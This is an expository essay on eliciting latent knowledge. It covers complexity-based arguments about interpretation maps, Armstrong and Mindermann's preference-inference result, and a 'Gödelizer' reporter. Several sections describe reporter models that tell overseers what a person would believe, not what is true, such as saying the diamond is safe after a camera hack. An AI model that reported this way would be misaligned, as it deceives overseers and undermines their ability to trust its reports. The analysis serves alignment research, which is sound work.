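We can learn nothing about the rock from Putnam's labels except the time. The human simulator's answers are informative, but they describe what a person would believe rather than what is true. They would all be right if we reworded "the diamond is there" as "someone who watched this video would think the diamond is there".

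### Which map gets longer

A map that finds a complex machine M in a rock has to contain most of M, because rearranging the earlier inequality gives

K(f, g) ≥ K(M) − K(system) − c.

When the system is a clock, K(system) is small, and the absurd map gets longer as M gets more complex, while the length of a real computer's direct map hardly changes.

For the human simulator, we have an upper limit instead:

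K(human simulator) ≤ K(H) + c,

where H is a person's way of drawing conclusions from a video. This limit does not rise with the size of the predictor, but the direct translator can get longer, as it did with larger patterns in the Game of Life. Greater complexity therefore lengthens the wrong map in the implementation problem and the right one in the translation problem.

Other restrictions that exclude absurd maps also fail to exclude the simulator. Millhouse discounts a map's length by the complexity of the machine it identifies, but the translator and the simulator answer in the same human terms, so they get the same discount and their ranking doesn't change. Aaronson's test is whether consulting the system saves any computation. The simulator passes, because working out what a viewer would believe about a complicated plan requires a forecast of the video. Requiring natural properties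 doesn't exclude the simulator either, because "what a viewer would believe" is a fairly natural property, unlike grue.

The human simulator will not always be shorter, since a predictor's concepts may be close to ours. But nobody has an argument that every human simulator is long, whereas we can show that, for a complex machine, every map from a bare clock is long in any reasonable language.

### Simplicity as a definition and as evidence

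Simplicity might be part of what makes a map correct, just as finishing first makes a runner the winner of a race. Whoever finishes first can't turn out to be the wrong winner. Or simplicity might only be evidence of a correctness that depends on something else, just as a fever is evidence of an infection. A doctor who relies on that evidence can be wrong, because a patient can have a fever without an infection.

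| Account | What makes a map correct | Role of simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett, Wallace | It picks out a pattern that shortens the description of the system | Part of the definition |
| Millhouse | It is short compared with the machine it finds | Part of the definition |
| Lewis | It best balances fit and naturalness | Part of the definition |
| Chalmers | It matches the system's causal structure | None |
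| Anderson and Piccinini | Physical and computational states carry the same information | None |
| Christiano and colleagues | It reports what the predictor knows | Evidence, or a way to steer training |

If simplicity defines correctness, the simplest map is correct by definition, but philosophers still compare the result with their own judgement. Williams showed that Lewis's measure could make our names refer to numbers. This is an objection only because we are surer that names refer to people than that Lewis's measure is right.

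The definition is defensible for computation. If a short map from a chip to an adding machine fits all the conditionals, it is hard to see what further fact could make the map wrong. We can usually accept the definition's odd results, such as a wall running WordStar to a very slight degree, because nothing else depends on them.

For beliefs, however, the shortest map isn't correct by definition. Suppose two predictors make exactly the same forecasts, but one represents solid objects and the other represents atoms. A thief will hack the camera, so both forecast that it will show a diamond, and both forecast that the diamond will appear at an auction next month. Suppose the shortest map that agrees with people's answers is the direct translator for the first predictor and the human simulator for the second. If the shortest map were correct by definition, the second predictor would believe that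 the diamond is safe in the vault while forecasting that it will appear at an auction.

A defender could require the map to make sense of the predictor's forecasts as well as people's answers, much as Lewis required an interpretation to make sense of what a person does. The simulator then has to account for the auction, perhaps by attributing to the predictor a belief in a second diamond, which makes the map longer. This helps, but not when the thief leaves no later trace for the predictor to forecast. The predictor's belief also still depends on which map is shorter, and that might change with the programming language.

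The overseers are also asking whether the diamond is there. We could define the predictor's "belief" as whatever the shortest map reports, but that would not change whether the diamond is missing. In this setting, simplicity can only be evidence that a map is correct.

Christiano and colleagues' informal signs of knowledge fit this view, because none of them involves length or speed. One sign is that the predictor's computation tracks the fact in general. Another is that, in the particular case, the predictor's output should do much better in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than it would have if the diamond had stayed. A reporter has clearly failed if it misses a fact that has all of these signs.

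### Dividing behaviour into goals and planning

The same question arises for desires. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two versions of radical interpretation, the task of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. The philosopher Donald Davidson's version starts from behaviour, while Lewis's allows all the physical facts, which for a neural network include its weights, activations and history.

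Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the version that starts from behaviour. They describe a person by a policy π, which specifies an action for every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

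Every reward function fits every policy, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward is. Suppose, for example, that Ben plays chess badly.

| Split | Ben's goal | How Ben plans |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | To win | Looks two moves ahead and overlooks threats |
| Indifferent | None | Makes these moves whatever the goal is |
| Greedy | To make exactly these moves | Always takes the best action |
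| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly these moves | Always takes the worst action |
| Negated | To lose | Reverses the goal, then plans as in the intended split |

More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π completely. Asking Ben doesn't help either. His reply, "I'm trying to win", is one more action, and if π includes what he says, every split in the table predicts it.

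A penalty on length would seem to be the natural remedy. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it doesn't remove the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy splits, which they call degenerate:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can obtain π by applying the planner to the reward. This takes a short instruction, so no pair can be much shorter than π.
2. Anyone who has π can build each degenerate pair with a few more instructions. For the greedy pair, the reward is 1 for doing what π specifies and 0 for anything else.
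3. So every degenerate pair is nearly as short as the shortest pair that fits.

Suppose that π takes a million bits and that each conversion takes 100. Then every pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100, so the intended pair can be at most 200 bits shorter than a degenerate one. The negated pair is also about as long as the intended one, because it adds only two minus signs. The result depends on using a reasonable language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged, because a rigged language could encode the intended pair in a single bit.

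Adding running time to the penalty doesn't help. The indifferent planner takes only as long to run as π itself, and the greedy pair can be nearly as fast if its planner may inspect the code for the reward. Limiting only the planner doesn't exclude the greedy pair, because its planner is trivial, and limiting only the reward doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because its reward is zero. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

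An AI system that chose the wrong split could do a great deal of harm. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker while holding a full house. She may want his money and think his hand is weaker, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think he has four tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, so an assistant that guessed wrong would work against her.

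### Is the intended split more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the intended pair is considerably longer than the shortest one, because it has to specify which parts of behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, seeing irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, changes how much people offer for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to derive the intended split from behaviour.

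One critic replied that these points show only that the intended pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for Ben's moves might apply Ben's real planner to his real goal. The degenerate pairs would then contain the intended pair plus a few extra instructions, so the intended pair would be the shortest.

The critic added that the argument would also undermine physics. We could explain the whole history of the universe by laws that act on simple initial conditions, by "laws" that list every event and start from nothing, or by initial conditions that contain every event and laws that do nothing. If we can use simplicity to find the right laws anyway, perhaps we can use it to find the right goals.

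Armstrong answered that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks, because it implies that Ben makes a mistake when he pays more because of an irrelevant number, but not when he pays more for better chocolate. The degenerate pairs imply only that Ben never makes mistakes or that he always does. A program that produces both the policy and a list of Ben's mistakes must be longer than one that produces only the policy, unless there is a short way to derive the list. The critic thought this assumed the point in dispute, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the goal, the list is easy to derive.

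The conjecture is unproved, as the critic says. But even if the intended pair is the shortest, it is shorter by only a few instructions, and a change of programming language could easily reverse the order. Physicists can also test rival theories by running an experiment from new starting conditions, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Ben would do in every situation and so has no experiments left to run.

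Another researcher proposed comparing the complexity of the goal with that of the behaviour, much as Millhouse compares a map with a machine. Someone pursues a goal only if the simplest policy that does as well at it is much more complex than a description of the goal and the person's expectations about the world. The greedy split fails this test because "make exactly these moves" takes as long to state as the moves themselves. The negated split also fails, because a very short program can lose at chess by resigning at once. But if a fairly short program could win as often as Ben does, he would hardly count as trying to win, so the measure works best for people who are good at getting what they want.

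Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of planning, and that we can't learn these from behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much such assumptions affect what we can infer about an agent that is still learning to act well. If we assume only that the agent's average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero, we can generally infer no more than its favourite action in each situation. If we assume instead that its probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value, we can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each situation.

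Examining the brain would provide more evidence than behaviour does. But Steven Byrnes, in an exchange with Armstrong, guessed that even a perfect model of a brain wouldn't help without a function from brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases. That function is an interpretation map, and we would have to choose it. Armstrong has written that we choose the division into goals and planning to predict people or to satisfy their preferences, and that it is not a natural fact about the world. If so, simplicity neither defines the right division nor gives evidence of it, and people's shared judgements about one another set the standard.

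### An honest translator with the wrong dictionary

A commentator who recast eliciting latent knowledge in terms of model theory argues that even a reporter that translates instead of simulating a person may not solve the problem. On this reading, the answers people give in training are a set of sentences, the parts of the predictor's network are the objects those sentences might be about, and the reporter is a dictionary that assigns words to those parts. An honest translator reports exactly what is true under its dictionary.

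Training therefore searches for a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true. Many dictionaries may do this, but only one is intended. The commentator called the others scrambled models. For example, a scrambled model might assign "diamond" to the part of the network that represents eggs and reassign the other words to match, as in Putnam's permutation argument. When people translate between two languages, speakers of either language can object to a mistake. Here only the teacher gives feedback, and the predictor can't object that "diamond" doesn't mean egg.

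A test question won't reveal a scrambled model if its answer follows logically from the training answers. Suppose those include "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "everything on the pedestal is in the vault". Any dictionary that makes both true also makes "the diamond is in the vault" true. Unrelated questions are a better test. The commentator accepted that more data and a complexity penalty should remove many scrambled models, since few things in the world have exactly the same structure. We can also change the part of the network that supposedly represents the diamond and see whether the diamond disappears from the forecast video, which should expose the egg reading.

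A harder case is what the commentator called a Gödelizer, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It relies on the same fact as Williams's construction, that a consistent set of sentences in standard logic always has an interpretation that makes them all true. A Gödelizer computes what the teacher would say, then constructs a dictionary under which the predictor's state makes that answer true. If a thief hacks the camera and the teacher would be fooled, the Gödelizer looks for a dictionary that makes "the diamond is safe" true. It might use a different dictionary for each question, although a penalty on running time could favour reusing one.

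The commentator admitted that this sounds contrived, since a reporter that has already worked out what the teacher would say doesn't need a dictionary. A length penalty would favor the plain human simulator, which leaves out the second step. Gödelizers matter if we try to exclude simulators by requiring every answer to come from a dictionary. The commentator also suggested that training might produce a reporter that constructs suitable dictionaries without explicitly simulating the teacher, but left this for further research.

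A Gödelizer labels the parts of the predictor arbitrarily, as Putnam did with the parts of the rock. A map that reads a complex machine into a rock has to contain the machine, but a Gödelizer only has to contain what a person would say, so it can be absurd and still be much shorter than the direct translator.

### Using the history of the model's terms

The commentator's remedy is based on how words get their meanings. "Neptune" refers to the planet partly because people gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Similarly, we could follow each part of a network from when it first appears in training. If the next batch of training data will teach the predictor to recognise cats, we can watch for a new group of neurons that responds to cats, label it, and track it as the network changes.

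People couldn't do this by hand for a large network, so the commentator suggested training a reporter to imitate experts in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks work internally. The reporter would interpret one piece of the network at a time, using that piece's responses to different inputs, an earlier version of the piece, the reporter's interpretation of that version, and the data the predictor was learning from. The hope is to understand the network fully while it is small and maintain that understanding as it grows.

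When two dictionaries are equally short and fit the finished network equally well, we may still be able to use the network's training history to tell which one matches what its parts learned to detect. However, a group of neurons that first responded to cats may later do something else, and training might reorganise many concepts at once. The plan also assumes that experts can interpret the early network correctly, which requires them to solve a smaller version of the same problem, and the reporter would copy any mistakes they made.

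Some questions may not have a single intended map. The commentator imagines a vault containing a lump of jade in 1763, a century before anyone knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A plan would turn the jadeite in the vault into nephrite, and the predictor represents the difference. If we ask whether the jade is still there, "yes" is a correct translation, but it leaves out a change that we might care about if we understood it. The commentator suggests that a reporter should consider how we might later refine our words, and warn us when the answer depends on which refinement we choose. A formal machine has exact states, so a map from a chip to a machine never has to allow for changes in what the states mean.
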